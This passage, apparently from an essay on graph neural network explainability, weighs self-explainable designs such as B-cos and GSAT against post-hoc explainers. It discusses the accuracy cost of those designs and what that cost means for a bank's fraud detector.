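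Developers of a new model have more choice. They can train an ordinary GNN and a self-explainable one on the same data, with several random seeds, to see how much accuracy they would lose. B-cos is a good candidate if the network can use sum aggregation and node-level explanations are enough. GSAT makes more sense when the evidence is in the edges or when a trained GNN already exists. Developers can still use post-hoc explainers to compare candidate architectures without retraining each one in a self-explainable form.

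The best reason to give up generality is high-stakes use, as Rudin argues, because people affected by a decision need more than a plausible guess at the reasons for it. Of the designs here, B-cos has the strongest guarantee, since its explanation comes directly from the calculation that produced the prediction. But a loss of 8 F1 points in a fraud detector would mean more missed fraud, more blocked honest customers, or both, so a bank would first have to measure the loss on its own data. Before telling a customer that changing one thing would unblock a payment, the bank should also test that advice by making the change in the input and running the network again.
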